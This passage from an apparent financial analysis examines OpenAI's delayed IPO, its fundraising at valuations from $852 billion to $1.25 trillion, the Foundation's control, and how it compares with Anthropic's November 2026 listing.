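Altman and Friar reportedly disagreed about when OpenAI should list. Altman wanted to do so as early as September 2026 at a $1 trillion valuation, and OpenAI hired banks and lawyers with that in mind, according to PitchBook. Friar had favored 2027 since October 2025, because of the company's spending commitments and the work of meeting a public company's reporting requirements. The two jointly denied any friction.

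On June 8, a week after Anthropic disclosed its own filing, OpenAI announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1, saying it expected the news to leak. It had not chosen a date and warned that "it may be a while" because of unspecified "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were working on a listing that could come as soon as the fall. Both accounts could be true, since a confidential filing does not commit a company to an IPO, as *OpenAI Files Confidentially for IPO, Following Anthropic’s Move Toward Public Markets* (The Energy Mag, 2026) noted.

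On June 25, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning toward listing in 2027. Advisers had told Altman that he could wait until then for a $1 trillion valuation or list sooner at a lower one, and he called any cut to the target a nonstarter, according to Quartz. The advisers were worried because SpaceX's shares had just fallen by about a third from their peak, though they still traded above the IPO price. SoftBank's shares dropped as much as 13% on the news.

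Quartz describes the $1 trillion target as nearly $270 billion above the March round's pre-money valuation of $730 billion. That overstates the increase Altman wanted, which should be measured from the post-money valuation of $852 billion. If the IPO proceeds came on top of the $1 trillion, the share price would have to rise 17%, from $687.69 to about $807. If the $1 trillion included $60 billion of proceeds, the price would have to rise 10%, to about $759.

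The later statements narrowed the date:

| Date | Expected listing | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Wall Street Journal report, cited by Fortune |
| June 8 | As soon as fall 2026 | People familiar with the matter, cited by Ghaffary and Lipschultz |
| June 25 | Probably 2027 | Unnamed sources of The New York Times, cited by Quartz |
| August | 2027, or sooner if growth stayed fast | Friar, to staff |
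| September 11 | Not 2026 | Altman, in an interview |
| December 1 | First half of 2027 | EconoTimes |

In August, Friar played down the IPO as "a milestone, another fundraise", according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Altman's interview the next month was the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list in 2026. The December date is the least certain, because *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) does not name a source for it. OpenAI was then still trying to complete a private round that people close to it described as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO (Dina, 2026).

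### Reasons to wait

Price is the best-supported explanation for the original delay. PitchBook reasonably infers that OpenAI expected a valuation below $1 trillion, because a company confident of getting that much would have listed. PitchBook goes too far when it adds that the advisers' caution implied a valuation no higher than the March round's. An IPO at $900 billion would have missed Altman's target but still exceeded $852 billion. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not held even preliminary meetings with IPO investors by late June, so the advisers were forecasting demand before any public investor had turned the shares down.

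By autumn the price explanation was weaker. In July, PitchBook had calculated that OpenAI would need about $49 billion of annualized revenue to be worth $1 trillion at the multiple investors were then paying for Anthropic. PitchBook thought this would take 12 to 18 months, but OpenAI reached about $50 billion by the end of September. OpenAI was also seeking a valuation well above $1 trillion from private investors, though it struggled to find enough investors.

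PitchBook also thought OpenAI wanted to avoid an awkward comparison with Anthropic. An S-1 published in fall 2026 would have shown OpenAI's $20.9 billion operating loss for 2025 just as Anthropic reported its first operating profit. A 2027 filing would add results for 2026, the year in which OpenAI had forecast it would break even before the cost of training its models.

Waiting to list has not much improved OpenAI's losses relative to its revenue. In the first three quarters of 2026, it had operating losses of $35.1 billion on revenue of $22.4 billion. The loss was about 157% of revenue, compared with 160% in 2025, and was already far larger in dollars than the loss for all of 2025. Leaving out training costs would make the loss smaller, but investors have good reason to count such a large recurring expense.

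Altman gave a different reason in September. He said it was "an ill-advised moment to go public" given everything happening in AI safety, and that OpenAI had work to do with the industry and governments. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI companies were moving irresponsibly fast. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, called the safety fears valid but wondered whether it was easier to talk about a frightening future than about present concerns.

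The order of events supports her doubt. The New York Times reported the lean toward 2027 in June, and Friar told staff to expect 2027 in August, both before Coxon resigned. Altman may have ruled out 2026 completely because of safety, but safety can't be why OpenAI first considered waiting.

Harrison Rolfes, the analyst who wrote PitchBook's July note, told Axios that OpenAI could also learn from Anthropic going first, by studying its rival's disclosures and adjusting its own (*OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*). OpenAI has been able to do so since Anthropic published its listing documents.

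OpenAI could delay a listing because the $122 billion covered its immediate needs and the share buyback at the $852 billion valuation gave employees some cash.

### Reasons to hurry

The strongest argument for listing soon is that OpenAI will need more money than private investors may be willing to give it. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, said in June that the company "doesn't have a lot of other places to look" for the capital it needs. Rolfes told Morningstar that OpenAI was "under capital pressure today" and had the most to lose from a delay.

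That seems to contradict his own note, in which he wrote that nothing forced OpenAI to list and that the March round would cover several years of cash burn at the 2026 rate. The difference is mostly in timing. OpenAI could pay its bills through 2027, but it would have to raise money well before 2028 because its projected burn for that year was so large. PitchBook warned that if markets were weak in 2027, OpenAI would face the same choice again with higher costs. OpenAI has since raised its forecast for 2026 cash burn from about $27 billion to $45 billion, which makes the warning more relevant.

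Listing first would also have had advantages. Lise Buyer, who advises companies on IPOs, told Morningstar that the first company to list defines which businesses investors compare it with and which measures of success they use. The second has to accept those terms or explain why it is different. With Anthropic already listed, OpenAI has lost that chance. It may also find less money available, because companies worth around $1 trillion each were competing for the same investors, according to Axios.

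Existing shareholders have reasons to want a listing date. Investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, by Garfinkle's count. SoftBank is under the most time pressure because two of its loans fall due in August and September 2028. If OpenAI listed at the end of June 2027 with a standard lockup, SoftBank could start selling shares in late December, about eight months before the first loan is due. If the listing came a year later, SoftBank couldn't start selling until after both loans were due.

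### What an S-1 would reveal

OpenAI has never published full accounts. Under SEC rules, a public S-1 would settle or narrow several questions that now depend on leaks and estimates:

| Question | What OpenAI would have to disclose |
|---|---|
| How does it count sales through partners? | Its accounting policy, which auditors have checked |
| When do its computing bills fall due? | Its material cash needs under existing contracts |
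| Who owns it? | The stakes of directors, top executives and holders of more than 5% of a voting class |
| Do its leaders profit from its suppliers? | Deals above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest |
| Which shares carry votes? | The rights of each class, with the company's founding certificate attached |

The most important disclosures in a prospectus would concern the computing contracts. Friar says they are flexible, while PitchBook describes the obligations as fixed. OpenAI would have to disclose how much it must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. The prospectus would also show how much of its revenue OpenAI owes Microsoft, a payment that PitchBook says is capped at $38 billion through 2030.

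Some information would stay secret after a listing. Companies must attach their most important contracts to their filings but can black out some of the terms, as Amazon did with the milestone in its agreement. The rules would not require OpenAI to publish what it costs to produce a token or how its directors decide that something is a safety question.

### The nonprofit's control and the mission

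A listing would not by itself end the OpenAI Foundation's control, because public shareholders would not get the power to appoint directors that comes with the Foundation's Class N stock.

Shareholders could still have some influence, because they can remove directors by a two-thirds vote. If OpenAI sold $60 billion of new shares at a valuation of $1 trillion, including the new money, the Foundation's stake would fall from about 22.3% to 21%. Assuming one vote per share, the Foundation would need allies with just over 12% to be sure of blocking a removal, up from about 11%. SoftBank's stake would still be roughly enough, but SoftBank might sell. However, a two-thirds majority is hard to assemble among thousands of shareholders.

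Listing would also allow many more investors to sue OpenAI's directors. Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporate code, shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit, the public benefit and other people's interests, but only if they hold at least 2% of the shares, which is about $17 billion of stock at the round's price. Once a company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough. Investors could sue if they thought OpenAI had neglected either its mission or their returns. These cases would be hard to win because the law strongly protects directors who make such decisions in good faith.

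Public shareholders could also put pressure on the mission without voting or suing. If OpenAI held back a powerful model for safety reasons, its share price might fall within minutes, and employees paid in shares would lose money. The directors would still have to ignore stockholders' interests in that decision, but they would see how far the price had fallen. However, OpenAI would probably have to disclose a delay large enough to matter to investors, which would make the safety committee's work easier to judge than it has been from its two unexplained requests so far.

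A listing could reduce the conflict of interest that comes from the Foundation having nearly all its wealth in OpenAI shares. After a lockup, it could gradually sell some of them and put the money into its charitable work or other investments. It would keep control of the board through its Class N stock, but the warrant would still tie part of its wealth to a tenfold rise in the share price.

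## The arguments over whether the price was justified

At $852 billion, investors paid about 65 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue for a company that was losing money. The price made sense only if they expected large profits later, and the case for it rests on four premises:

1. The market for AI models and the products built on them will be very large.
2. OpenAI will hold a large share of it.
3. OpenAI's margins will rise until it earns a substantial profit.
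4. Investors and lenders will keep supplying money until then.

The case for the price needs all four to hold. A large market won't help shareholders if price competition takes away the profit, and a company that would have been very profitable in 2031 is worth little if it runs out of money in 2028.

### How expensive the shares were

The ratio of price to revenue depends heavily on which year's revenue goes into it:

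| Revenue figure | Revenue | $852 billion divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | 65 |
| March 2026, annualized | $24 billion | 36 |
| OpenAI's forecast for 2026 | $35 billion | 24 |
| OpenAI's forecast for 2027 | $105 billion | 8 |
| OpenAI's forecast for 2030 | $350 billion | 2.4 |

The first two ratios slightly overstate the price of the business itself, because the $852 billion valuation includes the $122 billion of new money. Based on the pre-money valuation of $730 billion, they are 56 and 30.

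Critics prefer the multiple of 65, which uses revenue OpenAI had already earned over a year. Supporters can answer that past revenue is a poor guide to a company growing this fast, and choose one of the lower rows instead. But those rows depend on OpenAI's forecasts, which outsiders have little reason to treat as certain.

### Will the market be large enough?

The first premise has held up best. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion, so the two companies, which sell fairly similar products, together took in $27 billion in three months, an annual rate of $108 billion.

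The main objection is that people may use far more AI without paying much more for it, because prices keep falling. Anthropic's listing documents allow a rough test of this. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, even though lower prices and discounts reduced it by about $600 million. Price cuts therefore reduced its revenue growth by only about a tenth. That is reassuring for now, though competition could easily become fiercer.

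OpenAI's flat sales in October and November don't show that the market had stopped growing, since its customers may have gone to competitors. That possibility is a bigger problem for the second premise.

### Will OpenAI keep a large share?

Some of OpenAI's investors doubted the $852 billion valuation within two weeks of the closing. The Financial Times interviewed several for an article that The Irish Times also ran as *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026). One early backer asked why a company with a billion users, growing by 50% to 100% a year, was talking about business customers and code, and called it "deeply unfocused". Jai Das, president of the investment firm Sapphire Ventures, had not invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. He called OpenAI "the Netscape of AI", a reference to the company that made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, lost its lead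 to Microsoft and ended up as part of AOL.

Finance chief Sarah Friar replied that talk of unsupportive investors "defies the facts", because investors had offered more money than OpenAI accepted. That demand for shares doesn't show whether customers would stay. Another large investor gave a better answer, saying that OpenAI had been making too many bets and was now concentrating on a few. OpenAI also had more computing capacity than Anthropic, which was suffering outages. A person involved in OpenAI's infrastructure work said, "Even if our model is less good, we can just serve it."

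The quarterly figures support the doubters' case, at least for the spring. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter to $11.6 billion, which implies about $4.8 billion in the first. OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined revenue therefore fell from about 55% in the first quarter to about 37% in the second, just after the round closed, and stayed there in the third. The companies count sales through partners differently, which makes OpenAI's share look smaller, but the difference is unlikely to explain such a sudden fall.

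Das's comparison goes too far on this evidence. Microsoft gave its browser away with Windows, so Netscape had to compete with a free product that was already on people's computers. Google could do something similar by building its AI into search and Android phones, but Anthropic, the rival that overtook OpenAI, charges for most of what it provides.

### Will margins rise?

PitchBook made the best-developed case against this premise, arguing that OpenAI's computing bills stay fixed when its revenue falls. In April, its analyst Harrison Rolfes also pointed out that Anthropic had about one-twelfth of OpenAI's obligations and higher gross margins.

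The comparison of obligations is now out of date. By November, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, compared with the $665 billion of commitments in OpenAI's accounts in March. Anthropic's experience also partly supports OpenAI's decision to order early. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and some charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, largely because it had to rent capacity at short notice. Anthropic said that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

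But a margin of 15% is still far above OpenAI's −109%, and Anthropic does not have to serve roughly one billion free users, as OpenAI does.

The person involved in OpenAI's infrastructure work told the Financial Times that moving computing capacity from consumers to businesses was "trivial", and that business sales had much higher margins. OpenAI could probably improve its margins this way, but it would have to give less capacity to its free users, whose large number is one of the main reasons investors expect it to keep a large share of the market. The second and third premises therefore conflict to some extent.

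### What a 15% yearly return would require

Aswath Damodaran wanted investors to ask how much AI companies would have to sell to justify their valuations. A simple model estimates this for someone who bought in March 2026 and wanted to earn 15% a year until the end of 2030. That is a fairly modest return for such a risky investment, since US shares have returned about 10% a year over the long run.

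The holding period is 4.75 years, so the buyer's shares would have to be worth almost twice what they cost:

$852 billion × 1.15^4.75 = $1,655 billion

Suppose investors in 2030 are willing to pay 25 times annual after-tax profit, a plausible price for a large technology company that is still growing. OpenAI would then need a profit of $1,655 billion ÷ 25 = $66.2 billion. At a profit margin of 20%, for example, that would require annual revenue of $66.2 billion ÷ 0.20 = $331 billion.

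The $1,655 billion figure assumes that OpenAI issues no more shares after the March round. If later shares make up 15% of the company, the March buyers and earlier owners will hold 85%. The company must then be worth $1,655 billion ÷ 0.85 = $1,947 billion to give them the same return.

| Profit margin in 2030 | Revenue needed with no dilution | With 15% dilution | With 30% dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
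| 10% | $662 billion | $779 billion | $946 billion |
| 20% | $331 billion | $389 billion | $473 billion |
| 30% | $221 billion | $260 billion | $315 billion |

The middle column is probably the most realistic. OpenAI projected in July that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. The March round and the cash OpenAI already had would cover all but about $112 billion of that. If OpenAI raised the rest by selling shares at valuations between $852 billion and $1.25 trillion, and kept paying employees in shares at its recent rate, dilution would be roughly 12% to 17%. If it had to sell shares after a sharp fall in their price, dilution could approach 30%. OpenAI could borrow instead, but it would have to repay lenders before shareholders received anything.

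OpenAI's forecast revenue of $350 billion for 2030 would be enough to justify the price if the company kept 22% of that revenue as profit, assuming 15% dilution, or 19% without dilution. Alphabet, which owns Google, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024 and kept about 29% as profit. A buyer at $852 billion was therefore betting that by 2030, eight years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI would be about as large as Alphabet was in 2024, though somewhat less profitable. If OpenAI also matched Alphabet's profit margin, the buyer would earn about 21% a year after dilution.

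OpenAI's own early 2026 forecast implied a much lower return for shareholders. It put 2030 revenue at just over $280 billion and cash flow at $39 billion. If cash flow is a fair stand-in for profit, a multiple of 25 would value the company at $975 billion, and a March buyer would earn about 3% a year without dilution and lose a little with it. For a 15% annual return, investors in 2030 would have to pay about 50 times cash flow, which they might do if they expected profits to keep growing very fast.

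The required margin depends heavily on that multiple. With 15% dilution and revenue of $350 billion, OpenAI would need a margin of 16% if investors paid 35 times profit, but 37% if they paid 15 times.

A buyer didn't have to think any of this was likely. Without dilution, a 40% chance that OpenAI is worth $4 trillion in 2030 and a 60% chance that it is worth $100 billion give an average of $1.66 trillion, which is just enough to justify the price. An investor could reasonably have bought the shares while thinking they would probably lose most of their money. This makes the argument harder to settle, because critics who point to OpenAI's weaknesses are mostly describing the $100 billion outcome, while supporters are describing the $4 trillion one.

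### Raising more money in autumn 2026

OpenAI tested the fourth premise sooner than it had to. In mid-September it considered another private round before its listing. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, investors had started the talks and proposed a valuation of $1.2 trillion. OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, citing demand for its coding tool Codex and its newest models. The terms then changed repeatedly:

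| Date in 2026 | Amount | Valuation | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 15 | Not reported | About $1.2 trillion, proposed by investors | Financial Times |
| September 16 | Not reported | About $1.5 trillion, sought by OpenAI | New York Times |
| September 29 | At least $30 billion | About $1.4 trillion | Bloomberg |
| By October 23 | Up to $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | Financial Times |
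| By October 31 | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Financial Times |
| November 6 | $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion | Bloomberg |
| December 1 | The remaining $9 billion hard to raise | $1.25 trillion | Financial Times |

Bloomberg's September report, also published by The Straits Times as *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026), cited a person who said investors were leading the demand. But *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that no investor had signed a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main terms. That same week, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had failed internal safety tests.

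By late October OpenAI had lowered the valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Young (2026), in *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback*, links the cut to a fall in AI shares. Investors had also learned on October 8 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion by its usual method, not $70 billion. The $1.4 trillion valuation was 20 times the larger figure but 28 times the smaller one, and the cut lowered the ratio only to 25. A ratio of 20 would have meant a valuation of $1 trillion, so OpenAI gave up fairly little.

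OpenAI then accepted less money instead. It set a deadline of October 30, and some investors cut their commitments, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that the company also planned to approach wealthy individuals and family offices, which manage rich families' money. A week later it had $11 billion. Two investors said SoftBank and MGX had taken part, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

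The rest was harder to find. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which recounts a December report by the Financial Times, says OpenAI had extended the period in which investors could commit. One financial adviser said that not a single wealthy client had shown interest, and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that others complained about how little they could see of OpenAI's finances and how quickly it was spending.

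OpenAI answered that its annualized revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter and that it now had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of whom paid. The growth figure covered only the summer, and two days later The Wall Street Journal reported that revenue had not grown since September.

OpenAI could therefore still raise money, but not as much as it wanted at the price it asked. The $11 billion would cover less than three months of spending at the rate implied by its forecast for 2026. OpenAI could withstand the shortfall because it had the money from the March round. A similar result would be much more dangerous in 2028, when it expected to burn $85 billion.

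### The March price in hindsight

On paper, the March investors had done well by November. Accounts disagree on whether the new $1.25 trillion valuation included the money from the new round. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* attributes a post-money figure to the Financial Times, while AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026) calls it pre-money. The distinction makes little difference to the share price because the round was so small compared with the company. If OpenAI had issued no other shares since March, the price per share would be between about $993 and $1,009, or 44% to 47% above the $687.69 that Amazon paid.

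Some investors paid considerably more seven months later, which is evidence that the March price was justified. But it is weaker evidence than a 45% gain would normally be, for two reasons.

OpenAI wanted to sell $20 billion of shares at the new price but found buyers for only $11 billion, less than 1% of the company. In March it sold about 14% of the company. A company can often sell a few shares at a higher price than it could get for many.

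Existing owners also had a reason to support a high price. At least four of the six investors the Financial Times expected to take part (SoftBank, MGX, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz) had also bought shares in March. A 45% increase would add roughly $49 billion to the value of SoftBank's stake, far more than the entire new round. This doesn't mean SoftBank overpaid on purpose, but its purchase is weaker evidence that the price was justified than a purchase by an investor with no earlier shares.

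Many of the investors who refused to buy at a $1.25 trillion valuation might have paid the March price, so the difficulty in filling that round does not show that $852 billion was too much. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved, but the share price would have to fall by almost a third from that level before the March buyers lost money.

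We also can't judge from a later price whether the March buyers assessed the risks correctly, because they didn't know what would happen. They were right to expect rapid growth, as OpenAI's annualized revenue roughly doubled between March and September. But other investors became less willing to pay for that growth, and the ratio of OpenAI's valuation to that revenue fell from 36 to 25. The whole gain in valuation therefore came from higher sales. At 36 times revenue, OpenAI would have been worth almost $1.8 trillion.

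### Anthropic as the alternative

The best argument against the March price may be that Anthropic was a better purchase. Anthropic's most recent valuation was $380 billion, about 13 times the $30 billion in annualized revenue it reached by the end of March, compared with 36 times for OpenAI. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that buying into OpenAI's round made sense only if OpenAI listed at $1.2 trillion or more. That would be a gain of about 41%, which the investor found hard to justify when Anthropic was so much cheaper.

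The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. Anthropic had agreed its $380 billion valuation before much of that growth, and by April buyers of existing shares were paying more for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff that Anthropic was overstating its annualized revenue by roughly $8 billion because it counted cloud partners' share of sales. Even without that $8 billion, Anthropic's valuation would have been only 17 times its annualized revenue.

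Anthropic went public in November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. The shares rose on November 19, their first day of trading on the Nasdaq, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's banks then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, which would bring the total raised to about $93.5 billion at the same price.

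Dan Ives, a partner at the investment firm Yorkville Ives, called the result a sign of "strong demand among investors". The $1.5 trillion price disappointed others, who had hoped for much more. Reuters reported earlier expectations of roughly $2 trillion, although one Anthropic shareholder had suggested aiming for only about $1 trillion, according to Deutscher. The price was still nearly four times the valuation in early 2026, though new shares account for part of that increase.

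| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Latest valuation | $1.25 trillion, in a private round | $1.5 trillion, in its IPO |
| Revenue growth in the second quarter of 2026 | 18% | 144% |
| Revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 | 49% | 47% |
| Valuation divided by four times third-quarter revenue | 31 | 22 |
| Future purchase commitments | About $665 billion in March | About $895 billion in November |
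| Public accounts | None | Listing documents filed with the SEC |

Anthropic's listing documents include audited annual accounts. Quarterly figures in such documents are usually unaudited, but a company can be sued if they are misleading. OpenAI's 2026 figures come from leaks and private presentations, so investors have to allow for unpleasant surprises. This alone could justify a lower price for OpenAI.

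Anthropic's accounts also show why net losses are a poor basis for comparison. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter, but most of that was a paper charge caused by the rising value of its convertible notes, much like the charges in OpenAI's accounts. Its net loss for 2025 was $42 billion, according to Reuters, larger than OpenAI's $38.5 billion. Operating losses are more informative, and OpenAI's are much larger. The Financial Times noted that OpenAI's $13.5 billion loss in a single quarter exceeded all of Anthropic's operating losses since it was founded.

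Anthropic's computing bills also look easier to pay in the near future than OpenAI's. Ortutay reports that $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within 12 months, about the same as its annualized third-quarter revenue. On the rough assumption that payments are spread evenly, OpenAI's four largest known cloud contracts could cost about $123 billion in 2027, two and a half times its annualized revenue in November.

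The OpenAI Foundation's powers over OpenAI probably don't explain why investors preferred Anthropic, where people other than ordinary shareholders also have unusual control. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of its board, and Anthropic's founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Buyers accepted those terms, so the Foundation's similar powers need not deter them from investing in OpenAI.

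One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called OpenAI the "biggest loser" from Anthropic's listing, according to Landymore. Investors can now compare OpenAI's price with Anthropic's every day. At Anthropic's ratio of 22, OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would make it worth about $884 billion, only slightly more than the March valuation. But if OpenAI's revenue would be 40% higher under Anthropic's accounting method, as the disputed $70 billion figure implies, the same ratio gives $1.24 trillion, almost exactly the price OpenAI asked for in the autumn. Both results probably overvalue OpenAI, because it loses much more than Anthropic per dollar of revenue.

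The Financial Times was less pessimistic about the longer run. It wrote that OpenAI would hate to come second to Anthropic, as Pepsi does to Coca-Cola, but that it was "too soon to say OpenAI has missed its window" to lead the industry, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026).
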